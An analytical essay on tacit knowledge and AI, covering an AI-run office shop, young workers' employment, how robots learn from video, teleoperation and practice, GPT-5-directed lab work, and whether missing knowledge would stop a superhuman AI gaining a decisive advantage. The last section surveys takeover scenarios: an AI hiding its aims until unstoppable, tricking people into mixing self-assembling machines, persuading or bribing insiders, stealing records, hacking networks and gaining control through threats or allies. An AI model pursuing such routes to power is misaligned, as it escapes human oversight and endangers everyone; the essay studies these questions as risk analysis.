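Running a shop requires more kinds of local knowledge than most programming, and there is no test suite to check the work. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the AI testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices, looked for suppliers on the web and dealt with customers through the office messaging system, while people did the physical work. It kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context.

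The shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to nearly anyone who asked, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sold online for $15, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

Missing local knowledge is a poor explanation for most of this, because the model failed to act on facts it had. It charged $3 for a can of Coke Zero although a nearby staff fridge had the same drink for free. It may have lacked that information at first, but it did not change its plans after a customer pointed out the fridge. It also agreed that discounts made little sense when nearly all its customers worked for Anthropic and announced that it would end them, but it was offering them again within days.

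Anthropic later tried newer models with better tools for tracking costs and customers, and required them to check prices and delivery times before quoting. The shop then lost money much less often. Some of the improvement came from the models and some from the new procedures, which are a simple kind of codified knowledge. The shop was not a typical business, though, because it was in an AI company's office and many of its customers enjoyed trying to trick the AI running it.

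### Book learning and experience

If AI has most of what people learn from books but little of what they learn at work, it should threaten beginners more than experienced staff. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen suggested this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a study of American payroll records. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. In an August 2026 update, they found no widespread displacement of workers but put employment of young people in the most exposed jobs 19 per cent below that of their peers.

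These figures fit the idea that AI replaces codified knowledge before it replaces experience, but they use age as a rough stand-in for tacit knowledge. A firm that is unsure how many programmers it will need can also stop hiring graduates more easily than it can dismiss senior staff, which would produce a similar pattern even if AI did both groups' work equally well.

The economists Lambert and Schindler suggest remote work as another explanation. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are desk jobs that people can do from home. Beginners have traditionally learned these jobs by sitting near experienced colleagues, so a firm whose staff mostly work from home may prefer to hire people who need less training. Firms could then hire fewer young workers even if AI replaced nothing those workers know. The first *Canaries* study still found its result when it left out occupations suited to remote work.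 This is evidence that remote work isn't the whole explanation, but it could still be part of it.

Tacit knowledge could matter in either case, because it may protect the people who already have it or be harder to pass on when they work from home. But it does not protect a firm permanently. Shaw reports that Ford is trying to rehire senior engineers after it lost critical knowledge by replacing people with AI. A firm that keeps its senior engineers but hires no juniors may face the same problem when the seniors retire, because nobody will have spent the previous ten years learning from them.

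## Can video, robots and experiment supply what text cannot?

Junior engineers learn by watching senior ones, trying the work and hearing what they did wrong. Machines can now learn in roughly the same ways. Developers train robots on video of people's hands, recordings of robots under human control, simulations and the robots' own attempts. In some laboratories, a language model chooses the experiments and reads the results.

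### What each kind of data records

Video records how people move and when, including habits that nobody would think to mention. A camera above the bench in Glasgow would have recorded Checkhov's short loops of silk and the thread going behind his ear, whether or not he thought either mattered. It would not have recorded how hard he pressed, how tight the clamp felt or what he was looking for when he paused. The novices in Active Site's trial, who found YouTube more helpful than any single language model, could discover the forces that video leaves out with their own hands, which a robot that has only the video can't do.

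Ordinary video does not capture even movement precisely. The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg explains in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025) that recovering exact three-dimensional motion from flat pictures is extremely difficult. Some developers therefore have people wear gloves or wrist trackers that record the position of their hands directly.

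In teleoperation, a person steers a robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the position of every motor. This produces commands a robot can execute, but every minute of data takes at least a minute of a skilled operator's time. The robotics company Generalist says in *GEN-1* (2026) that operators tend to be slow and less fluid because they cannot feel what the robot touches, see poorly and have to cope with delays. Teleoperation can therefore lose some of the bodily skill it is meant to capture, such as judging a clamp by feel.

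Simulation is much cheaper because a computer can run many virtual robots at once. It works well for walking: Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a single controller on about 1,000 simulated bodies with two, four or six legs, and it then controlled real robots without further training. Handling objects is harder to simulate because the result depends on friction and tiny changes of shape, which are difficult to measure. According to Goldberg, an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. A simulator is in effect codified knowledge, so it leaves out whatever has not been codified. For example, if nobody has worked out how skin grease changes the friction of silk, the simulated thread will not slip as the real one does.

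### Why copying goes wrong

The simplest way to use demonstrations is imitation learning, in which a robot learns to predict what the demonstrator did next. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, a paper from the company Physical Intelligence, write the objective as maximising the average of

log π(*a* | *o*, *ℓ*).

Here *o* is what the robot observes (camera images and the positions of its joints), *ℓ* is the instruction, *a* is the demonstrator's next short sequence of movements, and π is the probability that the robot's controller, or policy, gives to that sequence. This is the training objective of a language model, with movements in place of words.

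Good demonstrators rarely make mistakes, so their recordings contain few examples of how to recover from one. If a robot grips a towel two centimetres from the corner instead of at the corner, the towel hangs differently from any in the demonstrations. The policy's next prediction is then a little worse, which takes the robot further from the situations in the demonstrations.

When a policy cannot recover from its mistakes, the number of bad decisions grows faster than the length of the task. A policy that makes one mistake in every 1,000 decisions and always recovers at once would average 0.1 bad decisions in a task of 100 decisions and 0.2 in a task of 200. If it never recovered, every decision after the first mistake would also be bad, and the averages would be about 5 and 19, so doubling the length of the task would nearly quadruple the number of bad decisions.

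In *π∗0.6*, also from Physical Intelligence, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) add that a policy trained only by imitation can at best match its demonstrations. One partial remedy is to have an operator watch the robot work and take over when it goes wrong. The operator's corrections supply the missing examples of recovery.

### From words to motor commands

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, connects what it learned from text to what a robot does. Developers start with a model already trained on web pages and pictures, then train it to output movements as well as words. Google DeepMind's RT-2 made the approach well known in 2023.

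Black and colleagues' model, π0.5, makes each decision in two stages. Given the instruction "clean the kitchen" and the view from its cameras, it first writes a smaller task, such as "pick up the plate". It then generates a short sequence of commands for the arms, grippers, wheels and torso, at 50 a second. In symbols, with *s* for the smaller task,

π(*a*, *s* | *o*, *ℓ*) = π(*s* | *o*, *ℓ*) × π(*a* | *o*, *s*).

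The first factor can draw on anything written about kitchens. The second has to come mostly from data about movement.

Physical Intelligence used about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots tidying about 100 homes, but these made up only 2.4 per cent of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from other kinds of robot, the web and people's descriptions of each step. The company later added examples in which supervisors talked a robot through a job one step at a time.

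Black and colleagues then tried the model in three real homes that were not in its training data. It consistently succeeded at tasks such as putting dishes in the sink and clothes in the laundry basket, many of which took two to five minutes. The scoring gave partial credit, so moving half the dishes earned about 50 per cent.

A more informative experiment, in mock homes, varied the number of places in the mobile-robot data from 3 to 104. Performance generally improved with more places. With 104, the model did about as well as a version trained in the test homes. Another version, trained in the test homes but without the data from other robots and the web, did much worse. For these tasks, broad experience helped more than local knowledge. People put dishes in a sink in much the same way everywhere, so this result is less surprising than it would be for finding where a particular family keeps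 its spare keys.

Black and colleagues also removed parts of the training data to see what each contributed. Removing the web data made no significant difference to the household tasks, but the robot became much worse at following instructions about kinds of object it had never handled. Removing the data from other robots made it worse at both. Text and pictures seem to have helped the model identify the object named in an instruction, while it seems to have learned how to pick objects up from recordings of robots.

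Newer models, too, can understand physical scenes without being equally able to act in them. *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026) reports that a small model with 8 billion parameters scored an average of 72.5 on 28 tests of understanding the physical world, about level with GPT-6 Astra. The paper offers only selected examples as evidence that the model can also produce useful movements.

### Learning from human hands

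Human hands differ from robot grippers, so it was unclear how much a robot could learn from watching people. *EgoScale* (2026) is the clearest public test of this. The first stage of training used 20,854 hours of video from cameras people wore as they worked. The second used about 50 hours of data from people wearing gloves, trackers and cameras arranged to match the robot's. Only about 4 hours of data came from a robot.

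The EgoScale researchers repeated the training with different amounts of video. According to the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), the robot's average task completion rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000, or about 9 or 10 percentage points for each doubling. The error in predicting people's hand movements also fell by nearly the same amount with each doubling, a pattern called a log-linear scaling law. This pattern can't continue forever, because the error would eventually fall below zero. Most of the tests used a robot hand with 22 joints that moves much like a person's, although the video also helped with a three-fingered hand.

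*Motus2* (2026) found a similar trend with video from paired cameras, which capture depth. It compared only four dataset sizes and measured how well the model predicted human movements, not how well a robot performed.

A robot may learn more from watching people once it has broad experience of its own. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Physical Intelligence reports that human video became more useful as a model's earlier robot training became more diverse. In a task with eggs, more diverse robot training alone was not enough, but adding video of people doing the task improved performance significantly. Similarly, in the companies Szulanski studied, a plant could not copy a good practice unless its staff already understood enough to use it.

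Generalist has collected far more data than anyone else described here. It calls what it wants robots to learn "physical commonsense", an intuition of physics "compiled into reflex and muscle memory", which is close to a definition of somatic tacit knowledge. People wearing inexpensive devices record themselves at work in homes, warehouses and factories. In November 2025 the company reported 270,000 hours of data and a power law,

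*L*(*D*) = (*D*c / *D*)^α,

where *L* is the error in predicting the next movement, *D* is the amount of data, and *D*c and α are constants for the task (*GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* gives the details). If α were 0.1, for example, doubling the data would reduce the error by about 7 per cent.

By April 2026 the company had half a million hours and a new model, GEN-1, which needed only about an hour of robot data for each new task. In its own tests, Generalist reports an average success rate of 99 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for its previous model and 19 per cent for one without the earlier training. Those averages match the figures for just three tasks: servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. Generalist describes the tasks as simple and acknowledges that GEN-1 did not reach 99 per cent on every task it tried. The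 results are still impressive, since packing a phone involves small adjustments of grip that people find hard to describe. But the robots repeated familiar jobs, so the 99 per cent is little evidence of how they would do in an unfamiliar place.

### Practice

A robot that tries a task can learn how to handle its own mistakes. Amin and colleagues trained π∗0.6 this way. The robot attempts a task, an operator sometimes intervenes, and a person marks the attempt as a success or a failure. A second network learns to estimate from the camera images how many steps the robot still needs, with failure counted as a very large number of steps.

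The estimates let the developers grade each part of an attempt without anyone explaining what was good about it. Suppose the network estimates that a robot needs 100 more steps to fold a shirt, and ten steps later it estimates 80. The robot has saved ten steps, because 100 − (10 + 80) = 10. If it had dropped a sleeve and the new estimate were 115, the result would be −25. The developers label movements that score above a threshold "positive" and the rest "negative", and the model learns from both. When the robot is in use, the model receives the "positive" label, which makes it more likely to produce better movements.

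This more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour at making espresso and at folding varied laundry, and at least halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. Another folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. Amin and colleagues note that human corrections alone would probably not have produced these improvements, because an operator can correct a large mistake but can't easily make a robot a little faster.

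The Glasgow physicists learned to grease a thread in much the same way, using the *Q* from each run as feedback. A robot with a suitable hand could in principle do the same, though it would still have to wait for the pump. Practice also works only if someone can recognise success. In one laundry test, a folded T-shirt counted as a success only if its collar faced up, and a person had to set that rule.

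Another approach is to have a model predict what an action will do before the robot performs it. *From World Action Models to Embodied Brains* (2026) argues that physical skill takes more than mapping observations directly to actions, because actions change the world and a good worker anticipates the change. Such predictions could save a robot some failed attempts, but they would be least reliable for materials it had rarely touched.

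### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg doubts that robots will soon have enough data to match the success of chatbots. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. When he wrote in August 2025, the largest reported robot teleoperation dataset contained about one year of data.

Goldberg offers this as a measure of the problem more than as a forecast, and he expects general-purpose robots eventually. He proposes building robots that rely partly on conventional engineering, so that they are dependable enough to sell now and can collect data while they work. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, had gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. He repeated the argument in *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (2026), an interview with Jim Euchner.

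The table converts the main collections to years of continuous recording:

| Collection | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile robots in homes, for π0.5 | about 400 | 0.05 |
| Human video for EgoScale | 20,854 | 2.4 |
| Ambi's package sorters | about 190,000 | 22 |
| Generalist, November 2025 | 270,000 | 31 |
| Generalist, April 2026 | over 500,000 | 57 |
| All of YouTube, by Goldberg's estimate | about 307 million | 35,000 |
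| Text and images for a large model, by Goldberg's estimate | about 877 million | 100,000 |

Generalist replies that robotics is "No Longer Limited By Data". In late 2025 the company was adding 10,000 hours of data a week, or about 59 years' worth each year. At that rate, it would reach Goldberg's total in roughly 1,700 years. If its stock of data doubled every year, it would get there in about 11. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on how fast collection grows.

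The estimate also depends on its target, which is the weaker part, because nobody has shown that a robot needs as much data about movement as a chatbot needs text. A VLA gets much of its knowledge of objects and instructions from earlier training on text and images, and EgoScale improved a robot's skill considerably with less than three years of video. Hours are also a crude measure of training data. Generalist found that the quality and variety of its data mattered more than the amount, and 22 years of sorting packages may teach a robot less about kitchens than a few weeks in different homes. Goldberg's comparison is good evidence that robots had much less experience to learn from than chatbots did in 2025, but it does not establish how much robots need.

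### Models that direct experiments

An experiment can reveal something that nobody has noticed, which goes beyond teaching a robot a skill that people already have. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a test, run with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio, of whether GPT-5 could improve a standard procedure for joining pieces of DNA and getting them into harmless bacteria. In each of five rounds, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten versions of the joining step, scientists carried them out, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round. It also proposed 13 ways of getting the DNA into the bacteria. The scientists answered clarifying questions but gave no advice.

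The best combination produced 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of DNA as a commercial kit's standard method. A new joining reaction with two added proteins improved the result 2.6-fold. The other change, simply concentrating the bacteria before adding the DNA, improved it 36-fold. Scientists generally avoid handling these cells so roughly because they consider them fragile. They may have been taking unnecessary care, like the laser builders who thought their electrodes had to be machined precisely.

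The scientists first tested each version only once, so some of the best early results were probably due to luck. When they retested the eight best joining reactions, many of the gains shrank. The final figure comes from three repeated experiments. OpenAI does not expect the new joining reaction to replace the simpler standard one for most purposes.

Red Queen Bio and another company also built a robot to carry out the procedure. It got nearly the same relative improvement from an earlier version of GPT-5's method (2.13-fold, compared with 2.39-fold by hand). The robot could therefore be used to tell which method was better, even though it produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as people did with both the old method and the new one. OpenAI says the robot may have lacked the "nuances of manual cell handling", among other things.

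OpenAI's second project used an automated laboratory belonging to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to try to make a fluorescent protein more cheaply from a mixture containing the contents of broken-up bacteria. GPT-5 designed nearly 30,000 mixtures in six rounds over six months, and machines prepared and measured them. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* a cost of $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best published recipe. The yield rose by 27 per cent.

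Only part of the 40 per cent saving, from $698 to $422 a gram, was due to GPT-5. Cell extract and DNA accounted for more than 90 per cent of the published recipe's cost, and the set-up fixed both at smaller doses for every mixture. With the published doses and the new yield, the cost would have been roughly $530 a gram. The big improvement in the fourth round came after people had prepared better extract and DNA, and had given GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the best recipe. The $698 also comes from another laboratory's paper, and people ran the tests behind the $422 by hand in small tubes, where the reaction gets more oxygen.

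Even so, GPT-5 contributed ideas that were not in its instructions. Before it received the paper, it had suggested several of the cheap ingredients that the published recipe depended on. Only two of its 480 plates of experiments had fundamental design faults. But when the researchers tried one of the best new mixtures on 12 other proteins, only six appeared clearly.

People still did much of the skilled laboratory work. They wrote the instructions for the machines, prepared and loaded the ingredients, and bought new ones GPT-5 requested. Early on, supposedly identical mixtures gave results that varied by more than 40 per cent. GPT-5 noted the problem in its laboratory notebook, but people tested the solutions by hand and found ways to dispense them more accurately and stop some ingredients settling out. Typical variation fell to 17 per cent. OpenAI's own summary, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of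 cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), concludes that laboratory work has "practical details that need experienced operators".

OpenAI has since used unpublished data to test whether models can predict how a change to a real laboratory procedure affects the result. *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* reports that GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for biology, scored 63.2 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8. Laboratories that share the outcome of every trial with a model, including the failures that journals leave out, should give later models more to learn from.

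Both of OpenAI's projects suited this method because each had a numerical goal and each round took days or weeks. GPT-5 also chose from variables that people had listed or could add. A model searching for a better TEA laser in the same way would have found the effect of the capacitor leads' length only if somebody had included it as a variable or the model had suggested it.

### What can be learned, and what can be copied

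These routes close some gaps better than others. Video and experiment are most useful for relational tacit knowledge that people could have explained but never noticed they had. Robots can acquire somatic skill through teleoperation and practice, and practice works better where the operator's own sense of touch matters. A robot has a body, which removes part of Dreyfus's objection, but a gripper and cameras do not give it human needs or physical fatigue.

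Collective tacit knowledge is harder to supply in these ways. A robot can practise folding shirts until it never fails, but it can't discover by folding them that one customer wants hers on hangers. Generalist makes a similar point, that success depends on the workflow and the user, and that a robot's unwanted improvisations can be a liability. Some of this knowledge is in text, and some can come from people's corrections. To get local knowledge, a robot needs a working camera in the right place, and even then the camera can't show it why someone left a pallet there this morning.

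Once a robot has learned a skill, its developer can copy the trained model to every other robot of the same type, which is a large advantage over human apprentices. Checkhov had to spend weeks in Glasgow to pass on his technique, and the physicists he taught could not copy it to their colleagues. A thousand robots can also practise separately and pool what they learn, so a skill that takes 10,000 hours of trials could be learned in ten hours if the trials can run in parallel.

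Copying is less exact when the machines differ. Black and colleagues ran π0.5 on two types of mobile robot, but the two types had similar arms and grippers. GEN-1 needs about an hour of data for a new task on a particular robot. Even two robots of the same design may have different wear in their joints. Copying a model also copies its faults. If one robot has learned through practice a grip that slowly damages valves, every robot with the same model will use that grip until somebody notices the damage.

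## Would missing knowledge keep a superhuman AI from a decisive advantage?

An AI system that could out-think the best people in almost every field would still lack knowledge that its training left out, such as how a clamp feels, what is in a rival's locked files and what happened this morning. People disagree about how much of this knowledge the system would need to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and how long it would take to get it. A developer who can copy a skill to a thousand robots has to acquire it only once, so whether an AI system could dominate the world may depend partly on how soon it, or its owner, could first get the necessary knowledge.

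### Why the limit might hold

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, since better software let them drive in more conditions and so collect better data. But this took more than two decades, because mistakes on the road are dangerous and developers could make each round of testing only slightly broader than the last.

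Narayanan and Kapoor think unwritten knowledge slows things down further, because a system may have to repeat such a loop in every industry, or even every firm. One of their examples is a sepsis-prediction tool that seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. A system would often need to experiment on people to learn things that nobody knows yet, such as whether a drug or an economic policy works, and societies will probably not let anyone do that quickly.

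"AI as Normal Technology" also objects to treating intelligence as power, which it defines as the ability to change one's environment. It accepts that AI will probably keep becoming more capable, but argues that people can prevent a capable system from gaining much power, for example by restricting its access and monitoring what it does. A later guide to the paper says its thesis should hold even if AI systems improve themselves, because many of the limits on their power are external.

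This argument is less reassuring about world domination than about ordinary business. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave out military AI, where a decisive advantage would matter most. Some of the slowness they describe also comes from restraint. Car companies could have collected data faster if they had been willing to accept more pedestrian deaths, and a reckless government or AI system might tolerate such harm. *AI is not normal technology* adds that AI's effects may differ from those of past technologies even if they arrive gradually at first.

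Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, asks whether being cleverer than people would be enough for a decisive advantage. She imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes his power to knowledge that other people accumulated and to a society that helps him coordinate with strangers. An AI system could read much of that knowledge, but people also learn by copying habits, and even a factory's owner may have no written record of the engineers' work that the factory depends on. Grace guesses that AI systems would still be better than people at absorbing society's knowledge.

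She also points out that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. One reply is that a million copies of an AI system, working at ten times human speed, would do as much thinking as ten million people. The copies might replace all the project's scientists, but most of its workers built and ran plants, which thinking alone can't do.

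Grace argues that power depends on money, allies and a reputation for being trustworthy, as well as intelligence. She points out that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and that elephants do not rule over gnats despite being more intelligent. These comparisons are a weak guide to a system that could be far more capable than any person and work in a million places at once. Grace accepts that the amount of capability matters, and thinks AI systems with the combined capability of a million human civilisations could probably take over.

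### Why a superhuman system might get round it

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom lists six abilities that would be especially useful to an AI system seeking power: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and making money. A system good enough at improving its own intelligence could use that ability to improve the other five. Manual skill is not on the list, presumably because a system with these abilities could get people or machines to do manual work for it. In Bostrom's main scenario, the system hides its aims while it prepares, and acts openly only once nobody can stop it.

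Bostrom also quotes a scenario by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about superhuman AI. In it, an AI system designs proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine, orders the ingredients from commercial laboratories, and pays someone to mix them or tricks someone into doing it. The crude first machine then builds better ones.

This scenario depends on two doubtful assumptions about missing knowledge. The first is that calculation can replace most of the trial and error in designing the machine. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold gives this some support, because it predicts the shapes of many proteins that scientists would otherwise have to determine in a laboratory. But AlphaFold was trained on structures that laboratories took decades to measure, and no such collection exists for machines nobody has built. The second assumption is that the helper can do the mixing correctly.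 Few of the novices in Active Site's trial completed its core tasks. A professional would be more likely to succeed and to ask what the mixture was for.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. A section of the book's online supplement, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, answers the objection that slow tests would hold such an AI back. It argues that a superhuman reasoner would look for other routes instead of waiting, and would learn more from the tests it did run. Engineers already adapt in this way. They test software constantly because testing is cheap, and often fix it only after it breaks. Space probe experiments are very expensive, so engineers work hard to get each probe right and fit as many experiments on it as possible.

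The comparison with space probes shows that people can run fewer tests when they have a good reason to. But space engineers can predict a probe's path from well-understood physics, and they test its parts on the ground first. Even so, most early attempts to send probes to the Moon and Mars failed. An AI system working in a field where less knowledge is written down would have a weaker basis for getting things right the first time.

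### What faster thinking cannot shorten

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a position between these two. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He lists five things that would still limit it:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells don't grow faster because the experimenter is clever.
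- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and governments.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Unwritten skill is not on this list either. Amodei assumes the system could direct laboratory robots and human teams, and so use their skills. He also assumes the system would respect laws and habits when he discusses them. A system that didn't respect them would be free of some human constraints, but people could still refuse to cooperate or switch off its equipment.

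An example with invented numbers illustrates the first limit. Suppose developing a new manufacturing process requires 200 trials of three days each, and the design of each trial depends on the result of the one before. The trials take 600 days, however fast the experimenter thinks. A human team that also needed two days to think after each trial would take 1,000 days, so a system that thought instantly would finish only 40 per cent sooner. If the system reasoned well enough to need half as many trials, it would take 300 days. Running four trials at a time would cut the original 600 days to 150, but only if the trials did not have to be done one after another.

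Real projects usually allow some of both. In OpenAI's protein project, for example, an automated laboratory tested thousands of mixtures in each round, but each new round had to wait for the results of the previous one.

A good experimenter can sometimes save far more than half the trials. Suppose a laser fails because one of 1,000 details is wrong. Someone who corrects one detail at a time may need 999 trials to find it, or about eight years at three days each. Someone who can correct half of the remaining details at once can find it in ten trials, or 30 days, because 2¹⁰ is slightly more than 1,000. This works only if the faulty detail is on the experimenter's list and each trial gives a clear result. A system with broad knowledge would probably write a longer list than a human team, and with the halving method, doubling the length of the list adds only one trial.

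Amodei thinks we need an "irreducible" number of rounds of experiments to learn what we cannot work out by logic alone, although many projects could run in parallel. He predicts that powerful AI would make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, but is very sceptical that it could make 100 years of progress in one. He expects a large gain partly because scientists could have made some important discoveries much sooner. They had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Better reasoning could have shortened that delay without any new secret or manual skill. Amodei acknowledges that his prediction is a guess.

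A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubts that anyone can be confident such bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. Amodei partly agrees, since he expects intelligence to find ways round many constraints over time, for example by using cells to learn what used to require experiments on animals. But people would first need experiments to check that the cells gave the right answers. The two therefore disagree mainly about how long it takes to find and test a way round.

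### Using other people's knowledge

Often the quickest way to use a skill is to hire someone who has it. An AI system with money could order a part from a machine shop without learning how the machinist made it, much as Hayek's can maker buys tin without knowing about the mines. It would still have to choose a good supplier and recognise bad work. Secrecy would make hiring harder, because the AI could not tell its contractors what they were making or let them share what they knew freely. Ouagrham-Gormley thinks such secrecy held back biological weapons programmes.

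People who will not sell their knowledge might still be open to persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 online conversations. In the first three experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The baseline for each group of persuaders was a chat about something non-political.

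Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted people's views by an average of 8.3 points, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more. The debaters had chosen the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes. Forty-three of them then spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place, but they were still less persuasive than the AI.

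The AI systems apparently won by supplying more information. They averaged 294 words a message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and reply speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were poor at identifying false claims.

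In another experiment, the researchers gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any of it to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence a person compared with a non-political chat, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 21.3 pence. But after about four and a half months, neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect on a new donation. AI's effect on political views also faded, falling from 12.9 to 1.9 points after five to ten months among the people who answered again.

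These results don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They had already argued that giving a small bonus to charity is a poor test, because people often donate voluntarily. An engineer who reveals her employer's secrets could lose her career, and the study did not test anything with such serious consequences. It also involved strangers, so AI might have less of an advantage over a colleague the engineer already trusts. But people can share much practical knowledge without acting against their own interests. A retired engineer, for example, may be glad to be paid to explain how a machine behaves.

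An AI system could also approach far more people than a human recruiter could. Suppose one specialist in a hundred would reveal a secret when asked. If the system asked 300 and each decided independently, it would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one who would. But if one in fifty would report the approach, the chance that nobody reported it would be about 0.2 per cent. Asking many people therefore works well only when the request doesn't need to stay secret.

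The system might steal closed records instead. In 2026, AI agents gained access to the non-public computer systems of outside organisations. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* points out that developers often cannot train on trade secrets or an organisation's unwritten practices. Theft could supply the trade secrets, but the system would need to learn the unwritten practices by watching people, asking them or experimenting.

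### Choosing a route that needs less

A system that wanted power would not have to master every field. It could choose a route on which it lacked little and could test its ideas quickly. The times in this table are rough:

| Field | What the system would mainly lack | Time to test an idea |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Almost nothing | Seconds to hours |
| Cyber operations | The layout and defences of a particular network | Seconds to days |
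| Persuasion | What a person wants and whom they trust | Minutes to months |
| Manufacturing | Process settings, the quirks of machines, manual skill | Hours to months |
| Biology | Manual skill, unrecorded conditions, the responses of living things | Days to years |

Results from 2026 fit this order fairly well, though they measure different things. Even Thinking Machines accepts that leading models can solve long-standing mathematical problems on their own. A written proof contains everything a reader needs to check it, so its validity doesn't depend on unwritten skill. In biology, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra failed most of the tasks that required planning a complete DNA-joining experiment. Generalist's robots did very well in the company's own tests, but only on a few simple, repetitive jobs.

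Cyber operations depend partly on knowledge that no training corpus contains, such as how a particular company has set up its network this week. But a program can probe the network and get an answer within seconds, and an intruder may find the administrator's notes inside. The break-ins of 2026 show that lacking such knowledge does not always keep AI agents out. Defenders can still disconnect machines and change passwords once they notice an intrusion, so the break-ins do not show that agents could keep lasting control of the systems they reached.

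Skill at mathematics and hacking would give an AI system a decisive advantage only if it could turn that skill into control over people and physical things. An intruder who wanted to run a chemical plant would need to understand what its valves did, and the operators might notice a strange smell before any instrument detected it. But someone can control a plant without knowing how to run it. Governments direct power stations that no minister could operate, because the people who can operate them follow orders or work for pay. An AI system could seek power the same way, through money, threats or a human ally who already had authority. Its main problem would then be getting people to obey, which is closer to Grace's point about allies and trust than to a lack of technical knowledge.

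AI research may be the most important of the mostly digital routes to a decisive advantage. Forethought expects it to speed up before AI systems master other industries. A system that improved itself this way would still need chips and electricity, so people who controlled those could slow it down.

### A ceiling or a delay?

Missing knowledge would permanently limit an AI system that could never get it or find a substitute, but would only delay one that could get it with enough time, money or experiments. Most gaps that matter for building things seem to cause only delays, because people close them by practising, asking, buying and testing, and machines can increasingly do the same.

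The most plausible hard limits on what an AI could know are facts that do not exist yet, such as a decision nobody has made, and the long-term behaviour of chaotic systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think people are already close to the limit in forecasting events such as elections, because chance determines much of the outcome. But these limits would also apply to the AI's rivals, and a decisive strategic advantage only requires being far enough ahead of everyone else. A general who cannot predict next month's weather is at no disadvantage if the enemy cannot either. Knowledge the AI lacks helps its rivals only where they have that knowledge and can keep the AI from using it.

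Waiting for trial results can greatly reduce the value of fast thinking. In the illustration with 200 successive trials, the system thinks instantly but still takes 600 days, while the human team takes 1,000. A human team that started 400 days earlier would finish at the same time as the system. But a rival with an equally fast system that started 90 days late would still finish 90 days behind, because both systems must wait equally long for their trials.

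Bostrom's review of past races for strategically important technologies suggests that the runner-up is typically a few months to a few years behind. A 600-day delay could therefore give some rivals time to catch up, but a three-week delay probably would not. Bostrom thinks a single project is likely to get far ahead if the transition to superintelligence takes hours or weeks, and that several could compete if it takes many years. The United States did not gain world domination from its nuclear monopoly, but it did not try to use the monopoly to disarm everyone else.

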